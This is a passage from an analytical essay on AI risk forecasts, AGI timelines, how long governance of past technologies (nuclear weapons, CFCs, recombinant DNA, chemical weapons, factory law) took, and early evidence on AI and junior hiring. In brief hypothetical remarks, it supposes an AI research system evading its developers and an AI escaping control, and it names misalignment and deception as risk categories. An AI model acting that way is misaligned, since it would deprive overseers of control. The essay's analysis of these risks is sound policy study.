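The superforecasters and AI experts may have disagreed because they imagined different speeds of progress. In the table, the superforecasters' 2022 figures for 2050 and 2100 are close to the 2026 panel's slow scenario, and the AI experts' figures are close to its rapid scenario. But another commenter quoted the tournament's finding that the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. If so, they disagreed mainly about what happens after AI becomes very capable, and watching the next few years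 of progress may not settle the disagreement.

### Twenty-four risks over five years

The institute's catastrophe question combines all AI dangers, so it can't show whether military or economic risks are more urgent. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, covers 24 categories of AI risk separately. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about the period from late 2025 to late 2030. The study used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts did this over three rounds and rated only the risks they knew about, so each category had between 34 and 163 raters.

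For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. On the scale, which MIT FutureTech has published in full, a harm is catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage that is harder to measure, such as a global collapse of democracy. The experts did this for two scenarios: "business as usual", in which governments and organisations add no new AI-specific protections, and "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

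Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm within the five years. Under pragmatic mitigations, five remained above 10 percent:

- dangerous capabilities, such as deception or skill at designing weapons (12 percent)
- weapons and cyberattacks (12 percent)
- environmental harm (12 percent)
- inequality and unemployment (11 percent)
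- power centralisation, in which a few companies or governments capture most of AI's benefits (11 percent)

Military use and misuse correspond most closely to "weapons and cyberattacks", which fell from 21 percent under business as usual to 12 percent with mitigations. "AI misalignment", the nearest category to loss of control, fell from about 17 to 9 percent. With mitigations, the military risk ranks slightly above the economic one, and loss of control ranks third. "Dangerous capabilities" doesn't help with the ranking because it covers misuse, misalignment and accidents.

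These differences are too small to rank the risks firmly. The 95 percent confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks under business as usual runs from 15.1 to 27.5 percent, which easily includes the figure for misalignment. A single five-year window also can't show when a risk will peak, because a risk that peaks in 2027 and one still rising in 2030 could get the same score.

The threshold for a catastrophe is also much easier to reach in some categories than others. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes one panellist who tried to price job losses by imagining 200 graphic designers on $50,000 a year who each lose a year's work to AI, a total loss of $10 million. By the same reasoning, 2 million people losing a year's pay at that rate would lose $100 billion, enough for a catastrophe on the financial scale. That would be a serious recession in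 one large country, but hardly comparable to a million deaths. US regulators typically value preventing a death at around $10 million or more, which would put a million deaths at $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent, but news coverage can leave out the distinction. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens with a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI will become dangerously good at weapons work or do damage that could kill millions of people. The experts didn't give a separate probability for deaths, and part of the one-in-five chance may reflect financial damage.

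The probabilities may also all be too high. Someone with no idea how to divide 100 points among five boxes might put 20 in each, which would give every risk a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. The highest average in the study is 21.5 percent, and even with mitigations no risk fell below 5 percent. The 2026 panel's figures imply about a 13 percent chance by 2030 of any AI event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Such an event should be more likely than a catastrophe from a single risk category, unless Saeri's experts were mostly thinking of catastrophes that were intangible or built up gradually.

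Saeri and colleagues note that experts on a risk often give higher probabilities than superforecasters, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. They also warn against combining the probabilities for different categories. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent likely, but these risks overlap and would probably occur together.

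The comparison between the two scenarios is more useful because the same experts answered both questions on the same scale. They thought ordinary, affordable measures could cut the risk from weapons and misalignment by nearly half within five years, and the risk from racing between developers from 16.6 to 7 percent. Those would be large reductions for a modest amount of governance capacity. These reductions depend on governments and companies taking those measures, but the experts also rated "governance failure", meaning rules and oversight that can't keep pace with AI, as one of the more serious risks.

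In the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), Neil Thompson, director of MIT FutureTech, says people would not tolerate risks this high in aviation or nuclear power. He is right about the contrast, but those industries can check their estimates against decades of accident records.

### When advanced AI arrives

Forecasts of when loss of control will peak also depend on when sufficiently capable AI arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's spring 2026 forecasts of when AGI will arrive. To count as AGI, a commercially available system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as a human.

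The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If the panel does agree, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. The superforecasters' median date is 2047. Multiplying the experts' probabilities by 80 percent gives a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. Experts therefore think AGI becomes more likely than not closer to 2057 than to 2050.

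Other people expect advanced AI much sooner. The AI Futures Project, which disputes the case for slow diffusion, expects AI to take over coding at a leading AI company around the end of this decade. In February 2026, 59 people who work on existential risk and AI safety estimated when AGI would arrive, under their own definition, and their median date was 2033. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose that kind of work, so their forecasts are weak evidence of what experts in general think.

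The table below applies these dates to the earlier invented example, in which armies need until 2038 (12 years) to develop doctrine for advanced AI and firms need until 2051 (25 years) to reorganise. It assumes that loss of control becomes a serious danger when the threshold in the first column is reached.

| Loss-of-control threshold | Date | Order in which the risks become serious |
|---|---|---|
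| Automated coding, AI Futures Project | around 2030 | loss of control, military, economic |
| AGI, panel's 25% date | 2039 | military and loss of control almost together, then economic |
| AGI, panel's median | 2050 | military, then loss of control and economic almost together |
| AGI, panel's 75% date | 2065 | military, economic, loss of control |

All three panel dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The whole order can change within the range a single group of experts considers plausible. Automated research could also bring the three dates in the top row close together, as in the earlier example.

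The top and bottom rows are compatible. Automated coding needs only one company with one very good system, whereas the panel's definition of AGI also requires the system to be on sale, affordable, and better than professionals in law, medicine and every other desk job. AI could write nearly all software in 2030 and still not meet that definition in 2050. The date to plan around depends on which milestone brings the danger. If a system that can do AI research could also evade its developers, 2050 is too late, even if the panel is right about AGI.

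Another answer from the same survey suggests that the experts think AI could have its largest effects before AGI. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, they gave a 35 percent chance that the impact will be comparable to that of agriculture or the rise of humans, compared with the roughly 20 percent chance of AGI by that date.

### The forecasters' record

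Forecasters have often expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In late 2025 the institute asked the panel about the hardest section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14 percent of that section in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33 percent, reaching the 2030 forecast about five years early. The institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

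That example is less dramatic than it sounds. A reader of the institute's report pointed out that the section contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The previous top four models had each solved one, but together they had solved three different problems. A forecast of 14 percent amounts to about two problems, and a few lucky solutions can change the score a lot.

A result from May 2026 is harder to attribute to a small sample. The institute asked experts to predict the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours, with more than seven months of the year left.

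Surveys of AI researchers have also shifted consistently towards earlier dates for human-level AI, after initially giving roughly even odds of it by mid-century, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The paper warns that the wording of questions and the choice of participants affect the answers. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoids part of that problem by surveying the same people again. When it repeated a question after nine months, experts and superforecasters had both raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040, with superforecasters raising theirs by about twice as much.

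This record is a reason to give the rapid scenario more weight. If the rapid scenario has a 20 percent chance and the slow scenario 80 percent, the panel's figures imply a 0.26 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and a 1.8 percent chance by 2050. At even odds, those figures rise to 0.54 and 3 percent, so the near-term risk roughly doubles even though the estimated danger of a given level of AI stays the same.

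Forecasters could underestimate AI progress and still overestimate the harm people will do with it, so low benchmark forecasts don't show that the harm forecasts are also too low. A benchmark score depends on the model alone, but harm also requires someone to deploy the model or attack with it, and defences to fail. In the tournament, the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. This is only weak evidence that the harm forecasts are too high, because predicting what other forecasters think is a different skill from predicting what will happen.

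Nobody has a track record on the most important questions here, the forecasts for 2050 and 2100, because none of them has come due. Superforecasters earned the title on questions that resolved within about two years. The institute hopes to use the tournament to learn whether forecasters who are accurate on questions about 2024 and 2030 are also accurate on those about 2050, but the answer will come too late to help anyone choose between today's forecasts.

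The same doubts apply to forecasts of government action. If AI capabilities arrive earlier than forecast, governments may restrict a model before 2030, because the dangerous systems that would prompt them to act will exist sooner. The gap of about 14 years between the first restriction and the first major harm could then shrink or grow, depending on which date moves more.

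## How long governance took to catch up with earlier technologies

Nobody can yet check forecasts of how governments will handle AI in the 2030s, but we can measure how long they took to control earlier technologies. Four dates are useful for each technology: when it first worked or someone first warned about it, when it first did serious harm, when the first binding rule took effect, and when someone could detect or punish violations. The last two can be decades apart, and an unenforced rule adds little to governance capacity.

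### Nuclear weapons

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two more on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August, so the first serious harm came only three weeks after the first working weapon. Some physicists had tried to act before any bomb existed. Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to keep their fission research secret. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI, reports that his efforts had limited success at best.

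In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada called for "effective enforceable safeguards", as Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020) recount in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*. The United States then proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have had an international organisation run all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it saw the plan as a way to make the American lead permanent.

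The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 and first applied safeguards in 1959, to a single research reactor in Japan. Negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty began in 1965, and the treaty took effect in 1970. By then five countries had tested nuclear weapons, and eight years had passed since the Cuban Missile Crisis.

The treaty required countries without nuclear weapons to let the IAEA check their nuclear material. For nearly 20 years inspectors concentrated on sites that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War they found an extensive Iraqi weapons programme that, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017), annual inspections had almost entirely missed. Some of the work had gone on in buildings next to the ones they were inspecting. Inspectors missed it partly because some governments had objected to what the IAEA Bulletin (1997) calls "fishing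 expeditions" for undeclared material.

In 1997, 52 years after the first atomic bomb, the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Joining is voluntary, and 138 countries had implemented it by December 2021, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The agency still can't punish violations itself, so it reports them to the UN Security Council, where any of five nuclear-armed countries can veto sanctions.

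Inspection powers can also disappear. Russia stopped American inspections of its arsenal in 2022 and suspended its participation in the New START treaty the following year (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024).

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), invented in 1928, seemed harmless for almost half a century. Manufacturers put them in refrigerators, spray cans and plastic foam. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. According to *Vienna Convention at 40*, a history by the UN Environment Programme, estimates of the damage then varied widely from year to year, and some people used the uncertainty to cast doubt on the whole idea.

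In March 1985 governments meeting in Vienna agreed to share information and to regulate CFCs if the science supported it. Two months later British scientists published their discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks* credits the Vienna agreement with making immediate action possible, because it had given UNEP the power to start negotiations. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. In 1992 they adopted a permanent procedure for dealing with countries that broke its rules.

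The first version of the Montreal Protocol required only a 50 percent cut in CFCs. Later amendments required a complete phase-out, which all parties had achieved by 2010, according to UNEP's *Ozone Timeline*. But the largest ozone hole on record appeared in the mid-2000s, nearly 20 years after the protocol, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. Open-weight AI models could similarly remain in circulation after a ban.

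### Recombinant DNA

In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from a monkey virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. The next year other researchers made bacteria copy foreign DNA. Scientists worried that an engineered microbe might escape and cause cancer or an epidemic. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to pause the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did.

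About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to restart most recombinant DNA research under precautions that became stricter as the estimated danger rose. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that took the same approach. They required riskier experiments to use more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory, and they prohibited a few experiments altogether.

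The guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money. Congress debated several bills that would have covered everyone but passed none. Researchers at the NIH-funded institutions could lose their funding for violations. In 1981 the NIH penalised Martin Cline, who had tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without approval, and he lost some of his grants.

The epidemic that scientists feared never happened, but the guidelines may not be the reason. The NIH began relaxing them within three years, as evidence grew that most of the experiments were safer than people had thought. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can agree to pause, but much weaker evidence that rules made quickly can contain a serious danger.

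The meeting also left out biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect a month later, in March 1975, without an inspection system. The Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge scale until, as Wasil and colleagues note, defectors exposed its weapons programme.

### Chemical weapons

A binding rule on poison gas came before the harm. At The Hague in 1899, governments agreed not to use projectiles designed only to spread asphyxiating gases. In April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, the German army opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it to the enemy trenches. Cylinders weren't projectiles, so Germany could claim it had kept to the wording. Gas had killed roughly 90,000 soldiers by the end of the war.

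The Geneva Protocol of 1925, in force from 1928, banned the use of chemical weapons but let countries make and store them. It did not provide for inspections. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Iraq used it against Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s.

Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, and it took effect in 1997. It bans possession as well as use, and its inspectors can visit any member state. Even this system has failed at times. Syria joined in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons, so the other members eventually suspended some of its rights.

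### The intervals compared

The table counts from the first working technology, except that the ozone row starts with the first warning and the chemical row with the first mass use.

| Case | Start | First serious harm | First binding rule in force | Working verification or enforcement | Years from start to rule | Years from start to verification or enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1972 | none of the kind feared | 1976 | 1981 | 4 | 9 |
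| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974 | 1985 | 1989 | 1992 | 15 | 18 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | 1945 | 1970 | 1972 (declared material) | 25 | 27 |
| Chemical weapons | 1915 | 1915 | 1928 | 1997 | 13 | 82 |

Some of these dates are debatable. Counting the Hague rule of 1899 would make the chemical interval negative, and starting from the invention of CFCs would lengthen the ozone interval from 15 years to 61. Requiring that nuclear verification include the ability to look for undeclared sites would move its date to 1997.

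The fastest of the four rules, the recombinant DNA guidelines, still took four years, about twelve times as long as open-weight AI models lag behind the best closed ones on average. The guidelines were also the easiest of the four to establish, since a funding agency issued them and they needed no treaty.

### What made the fast cases fast

The few firms that made CFCs could make money from the alternative. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* points out that they had substitutes available or in development. Fossil fuels had no such replacement. Recombinant DNA research had one dominant funder in the United States, and biologists could do the same experiments in a safer way. Those who complied lost some months but kept their research programmes.

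Agreed measurements helped too. Scientists could measure ozone from the ground and from satellites, and governments could count CFC production in tonnes. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and plutonium. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that AI capabilities have no equivalent measure, so an "IAEA for AI" could copy the agency's structure but lack the knowledge that makes it work.

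But good measurements achieve little when the most powerful countries want different things. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2008) argues that the United States supported the Montreal Protocol on ozone because it expected the benefits to exceed the costs, but expected the costs of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change to exceed the benefits. The US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously and, as Sunstein notes, voted 95–0 against the approach taken at Kyoto. In a reply, Daniel Magraw objects that the comparison understates how different the two problems are.

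The superpowers came to share an interest in controlling nuclear weapons much later. According to one analysis that Hatz reviews, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. If AI follows that pattern, the leading countries may agree on limits only after they have all built the dangerous systems.

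AI meets these conditions only in part. Few companies can build the most capable models, but others soon catch up. A narrow system could replace a general one for some uses, but a government that wants superintelligence for military advantage has no safer substitute. Measurement might improve if inspectors counted advanced chips instead of assessing what models can do. Another author in Hatz's review thinks this could make verification about as manageable as it has been for nuclear weapons. Inspectors counting chips would still miss a stolen copy of a finished model, which can run on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it.

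### Whether rules come from crises

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the London think tank Chatham House, argues that international rules rarely come from foresight alone. They think competition between the United States and China makes binding AI rules close to impossible for now, but that a crisis could change this by making inaction too damaging. Officials would have to decide quickly, and opponents would find it harder to block them.

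Their clearest example is the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986. Within five months, governments had adopted two conventions, one on early warning of nuclear accidents and one on helping the countries affected. The IAEA already existed, the Soviet Union was a member, and fallout had crossed many borders. But agreeing to notify other countries of an accident is much easier than agreeing on how to run a reactor. A convention on the safety of nuclear power stations took until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports.

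The financial crisis of 2008 also hit many powerful countries at once. The G20 countries created the Financial Stability Board out of an existing forum in 2009, and regulators agreed on the Basel III rules in 2010, which required banks to hold more capital. Banks had until 2019 to comply in full. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most effective at prompting reform when institutions, experts and monitoring systems are already in place. They add that poorer countries had little say in the new financial rules but were still affected by them.

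A crisis is not enough to produce binding international rules quickly. Hiroshima was a far greater shock than Chernobyl, yet the first binding limit on the spread of nuclear weapons took 25 years. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 changed American regulation but produced no treaty, and the Fukushima disaster of 2011 led to a non-binding action plan. Wilkinson and colleagues studied three crises in detail (the financial crash, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19) and treat the pandemic as a cautionary tale. Studying only crises can show why some lead to rules and others don't, but not how often governments act without a crisis.

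A crisis is not always necessary. Berg and his colleagues paused their work before anyone was hurt, and governments signed the Vienna Convention before they knew about the ozone hole. The hole still mattered, because it led governments to turn a promise to cooperate into limits on production. The best-supported version of the claim is that people create institutions out of foresight and give them power in response to a crisis.

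Wilkinson and colleagues similarly recommend that governments draft treaties now, agree in advance which AI risks are unacceptable, and give public AI safety institutes a formal role in an emergency. These steps would shorten the delay between a crisis and the response, but they depend on people still being able to respond.

### When the first crisis may be irreversible

Governments could write new conventions after Chernobyl because they were still intact and the other reactors were still under human control. Nobody would be in a position to do so after an existential catastrophe.

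Suppose a major AI crisis happens on average once every 20 years and one in ten is irreversible. Suppose also that governments do nothing until the first crisis, then bring in rules that end the danger. If the rules take 15 years, as they did for ozone, the chance of an irreversible catastrophe is about 17 percent. If they take five months, as after Chernobyl, it is still about 10 percent, because even an instant response can't help if the first crisis is irreversible. The crisis figures are invented, but any policy that waits for a disaster carries this risk.

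Smaller accidents might provide the warning instead. An AI system could escape control, do limited damage and frighten governments into acting, though gradual disempowerment might never produce a crisis. An accident would only serve as a warning if people noticed it, agreed on its cause and applied the lesson to more capable systems. Swedish nuclear workers detected Chernobyl's fallout two days after the explosion, while Soviet officials were still saying nothing. But an AI failure inside a company might leave no evidence outside it, and the company could blame a careless user.

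At least some of the rules against loss of control, and the power to enforce them, therefore have to exist before control is lost. Recombinant DNA is the only one of the four cases in which rules came before any serious harm and held.

### The limits of historical analogy

Four cases are too few to give a reliable average, and choosing different ones could easily change the answer. For example, companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, when doctors were already warning about it, and the last country stopped selling it for cars in 2021. Including leaded petrol instead of CFCs would replace an encouraging example with a 98-year delay.

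The usual precedents are also cases that eventually produced a treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the nuclear and chemical regimes the strongest precedents for binding AI rules. They are sensible models for designing an inspectorate, but a poor sample for estimating how long one takes to build. A fair sample would include problems that still have no binding treaty, such as autonomous weapons, where the delay is still growing.

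Survivorship creates a second bias. People can measure the 25 years between the first atomic bomb and the Non-Proliferation Treaty because no nuclear war destroyed civilisation in the meantime. Their survival doesn't show that 25 years was fast enough. If the chance of such a war was 1 percent a year, there was about a 22 percent chance of one during that period.

The dates also depend on the starting point. If the count starts with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a rule that took as long as the recombinant DNA guidelines would arrive in 2026, one that took as long as the Montreal Protocol in 2037, and one that took as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2047. Counting from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, would make each date ten years earlier.

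Calendar years may be the wrong unit for measuring how far governance lags behind AI. If automated research speeds up technological progress, a treaty that takes 15 years to negotiate might rely on inspection methods that are out of date before it comes into effect.

Many scholars reject the nuclear comparison in particular. Hatz lists their main reasons: AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, software is hard to detect, private companies do most of the development, progress is fast and unpredictable, and experts disagree about the danger. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* argued in 2023 that the two technologies were too different for the IAEA model to work well.

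*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends the model against some of these objections. It finds remarkable agreement among leading countries that advanced AI could threaten national security, and says the IAEA has been successful by most assessments. But countries may still build a technology they agree is dangerous. The danger of the atomic bomb was widely recognized in 1945, and four more countries built one within 20 years.

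Hatz defends such comparisons more modestly, arguing that they can be useful even when a policy won't transfer. The failure of the Baruch Plan is a warning against AI treaties that would lock in one country's lead, whether or not a data centre resembles a uranium plant. She also notes that history offers no counterfactuals, so we can't know whether a fairer proposal would have succeeded in 1946.

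Some differences from earlier technologies favour AI governance. The designers of the chemical weapons inspectorate modelled it on the IAEA, and AI negotiators could borrow from both. Public warnings about advanced AI also began well before any catastrophe, as they did with ozone. Most of the other differences, especially the speed of AI development and the number of people who can copy a finished model, suggest that governance would come too late if it took as long as it did for earlier technologies.

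### Labour and welfare law

For economic disruption, the closest precedent is the Industrial Revolution. Britain industrialised first and had no foreign example to copy.

| Event in Britain | Year | Years since the first large water-powered cotton mill |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Arkwright opens his mill at Cromford | 1771 | 0 |
| First law limiting the hours of mill apprentices | 1802 | 31 |
| First factory law with paid national inspectors | 1833 | 62 |
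| First national unemployment insurance | 1911 | 140 |

Britain's 1802 factory law relied on unpaid local visitors to enforce it, and mill owners widely ignored it. The 1833 law provided only four inspectors for the whole country. Unemployment insurance arrived a century after the Luddites began smashing machines, and at first it covered only a few industries. For much of the early nineteenth century, output per worker grew while real wages barely did, so many workers died before people like them shared in the gains.

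Parliament heard detailed evidence about children in the mills, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain most of this delay. Few workers could vote, and the mill owners had a lot of influence. The machines benefited some people and harmed others in the same country, so there was no shared interest like the one in protecting the ozone layer. Artificial intelligence could create a similar conflict if its profits go mainly to investors.

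Countries that industrialised later moved faster. Germany introduced compulsory sickness insurance in 1883, roughly 40 years after its industrial growth took off. It added national unemployment insurance in 1927, but mass unemployment soon overwhelmed the scheme, and a dispute over how to pay for it brought down the government in March 1930. A welfare system that can handle ordinary unemployment may fail when millions of people need it at once.

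Governments will probably respond to AI faster than they responded to new technologies in the nineteenth century, because most rich countries now have universal suffrage, tax records and a way to pay benefits. On 20 March 2020, as the pandemic closed businesses, the British government announced that it would pay most of the wages of furloughed workers. Employers could claim the money a month later through the existing payroll tax system.

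Emergency payments can therefore arrive in time even for a sudden AI shock, at least in countries with similar systems. Permanent changes to taxation, training and workers' bargaining power are much more like the changes that took Britain generations. The wage scheme cost about £70 billion over 18 months, and the government could borrow that much partly because it expected most of the jobs to come back.

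## Economic, military and cyber harms observed so far

Emergency payments help only if a government knows whom to pay. So far, AI seems to have most affected people in their early twenties whom employers decided not to hire. They are easy to overlook because most of them never lost a job.

### The employment gap for young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) measured this effect with records from ADP, an American payroll company. The sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how easily a language model could take over the work, then compared employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

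Since 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and risen by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed jobs now employ about 19 percent fewer young people than they would if they had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap arose because firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and base pay hardly changed.

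In July 2025 the gap was 15 percent. It had grown by about 5.6 percentage points a year until then, and by about 4.4 points a year since. The gap is still growing but shows no sign of growing faster, even though AI models improved a great deal in the last of those years.

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues give some reasons to suspect that AI caused the gap, though they don't claim that it did. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. The declines are also concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them rather than help them do the tasks, a pattern that higher interest rates wouldn't obviously produce.

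Their own checks also weaken the case. The difference between the most and least exposed occupations falls from 18 to 9 percentage points once they account for how many workers in each occupation have a degree. This could mean that something else has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI is best at replacing what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. Exposed occupations had also boomed early in the pandemic, and about 13 points of their 30-point relative decline since mid-2020 reversed that boom.

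The gap may also be much smaller nationwide. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The margin of error for the 2-point estimate includes zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs for young people growing faster than unexposed ones. The 19 percent figure is therefore a better guide to office work at ADP's mostly larger clients than to the whole economy.

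### Remote work, interest rates and graduate unemployment

The occupations that can be done remotely are largely the same ones that are exposed to AI, so it is hard to tell whether remote work or AI discouraged firms from hiring beginners. Software developers, for example, can easily work from home and use AI for much of their work, while electricians can do neither. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tried to separate the two effects using 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia.

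Lambert and Schindler first look at remote work and AI separately. By 2025, the junior share of new hires had fallen by about 5 percentage points more in occupations two standard deviations more exposed to either one. When they put both in the same model, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and often can't be distinguished from zero. They suggest that beginners who work remotely are harder to supervise and learn more slowly, so firms have less reason to invest in them.

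The timing fits this explanation. The economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT came out. His title also suggests that both causes could be at work, with AI taking over some of the tasks in junior office jobs after firms had split those jobs into tasks that people could do from anywhere.

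Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's test as closely as they could in the ADP data and found that AI exposure still predicted a falling junior share after accounting for remote work. The disagreement is unresolved, and the two teams use different records and define "junior" differently, one by age and the other by the seniority of the role. Lambert and Schindler say their results don't rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market.

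Interest rates are another possible explanation, since they began rising in March 2022. Iscenko and Millet (2026) call the AI explanation flawed. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, the gap between the occupations most and least exposed to AI hardly changes. But their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and suits factories better than offices, so this result doesn't fully rule out interest rates.

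In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for signs that AI had raised unemployment in the summer of 2026, which they thought might be the first summer when enough workplaces used AI for its effects to show. In the monthly government survey behind the official US unemployment rate, unemployment among recent graduates didn't spike compared with earlier summers or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate showed no significant increase either.

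This result conflicts less with the 19 percent gap than it seems to. A graduate who can't find programming work and takes a hospital job counts as employed. In the ADP sample, total employment among 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9 percent, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline in more exposed ones. The monthly survey also includes few people of any given age and occupation, so it could miss a moderate effect.

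Two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attribute about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18 to 24-year-olds since April 2023 to growing demand for AI skills, according to Higher Ed Dive's *The economy is shutting young adults out of career-entry jobs, analysis finds*. They measured that demand from job adverts, which show what employers ask for but not whether they are replacing anyone.

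### A natural experiment with a coding assistant

NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 US firms in which the heaviest spenders on AI increased their entry-level workforce by 12 percent in the two years after adopting it. But comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't can misstate AI's effect on hiring, because growing firms may be more likely to buy new software.

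Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, avoided this problem by using the timing of firms' contract reviews. They studied 5,414 multinational firms that already used GitHub, a platform for managing computer code, when GitHub Copilot, its AI assistant for large companies, came out in January 2023. Each firm reviewed its GitHub contract on a schedule set before Copilot existed. Buying Copilot was easier during a review because the lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers were already involved. The review date therefore affected when a firm adopted Copilot but had little to do with how fast the firm was growing.

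A year after their review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for a review, and they hired 7.6 percent fewer technical workers a month. Most firms would have made the same choice with or without a review, so the effect on firms that adopted because of one must be larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that technical hiring at those firms fell by 29 percent, from about 55 hires a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40 percent, while hiring of experienced ones didn't change. The firms didn't dismiss more people.

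Budget cuts that coincided with the reviews probably don't explain this, because the reviews had no effect on technical hiring before Copilot came out, or on the hiring of accountants afterwards.

Raymond and Dillon also estimate that the wider downturn accounts for at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022, so AI isn't the main reason for it. Among firms that never adopted Copilot, the monthly hiring rate dropped by a third between January 2022 and December 2024, from 2.7 to 1.8 percent.

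The case that AI has reduced hiring of junior programmers at large firms is now fairly strong, but it is much weaker for other occupations. Evidence from France fits this pattern. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, 2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, while total employment doesn't differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

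### Why national totals lag behind the technology

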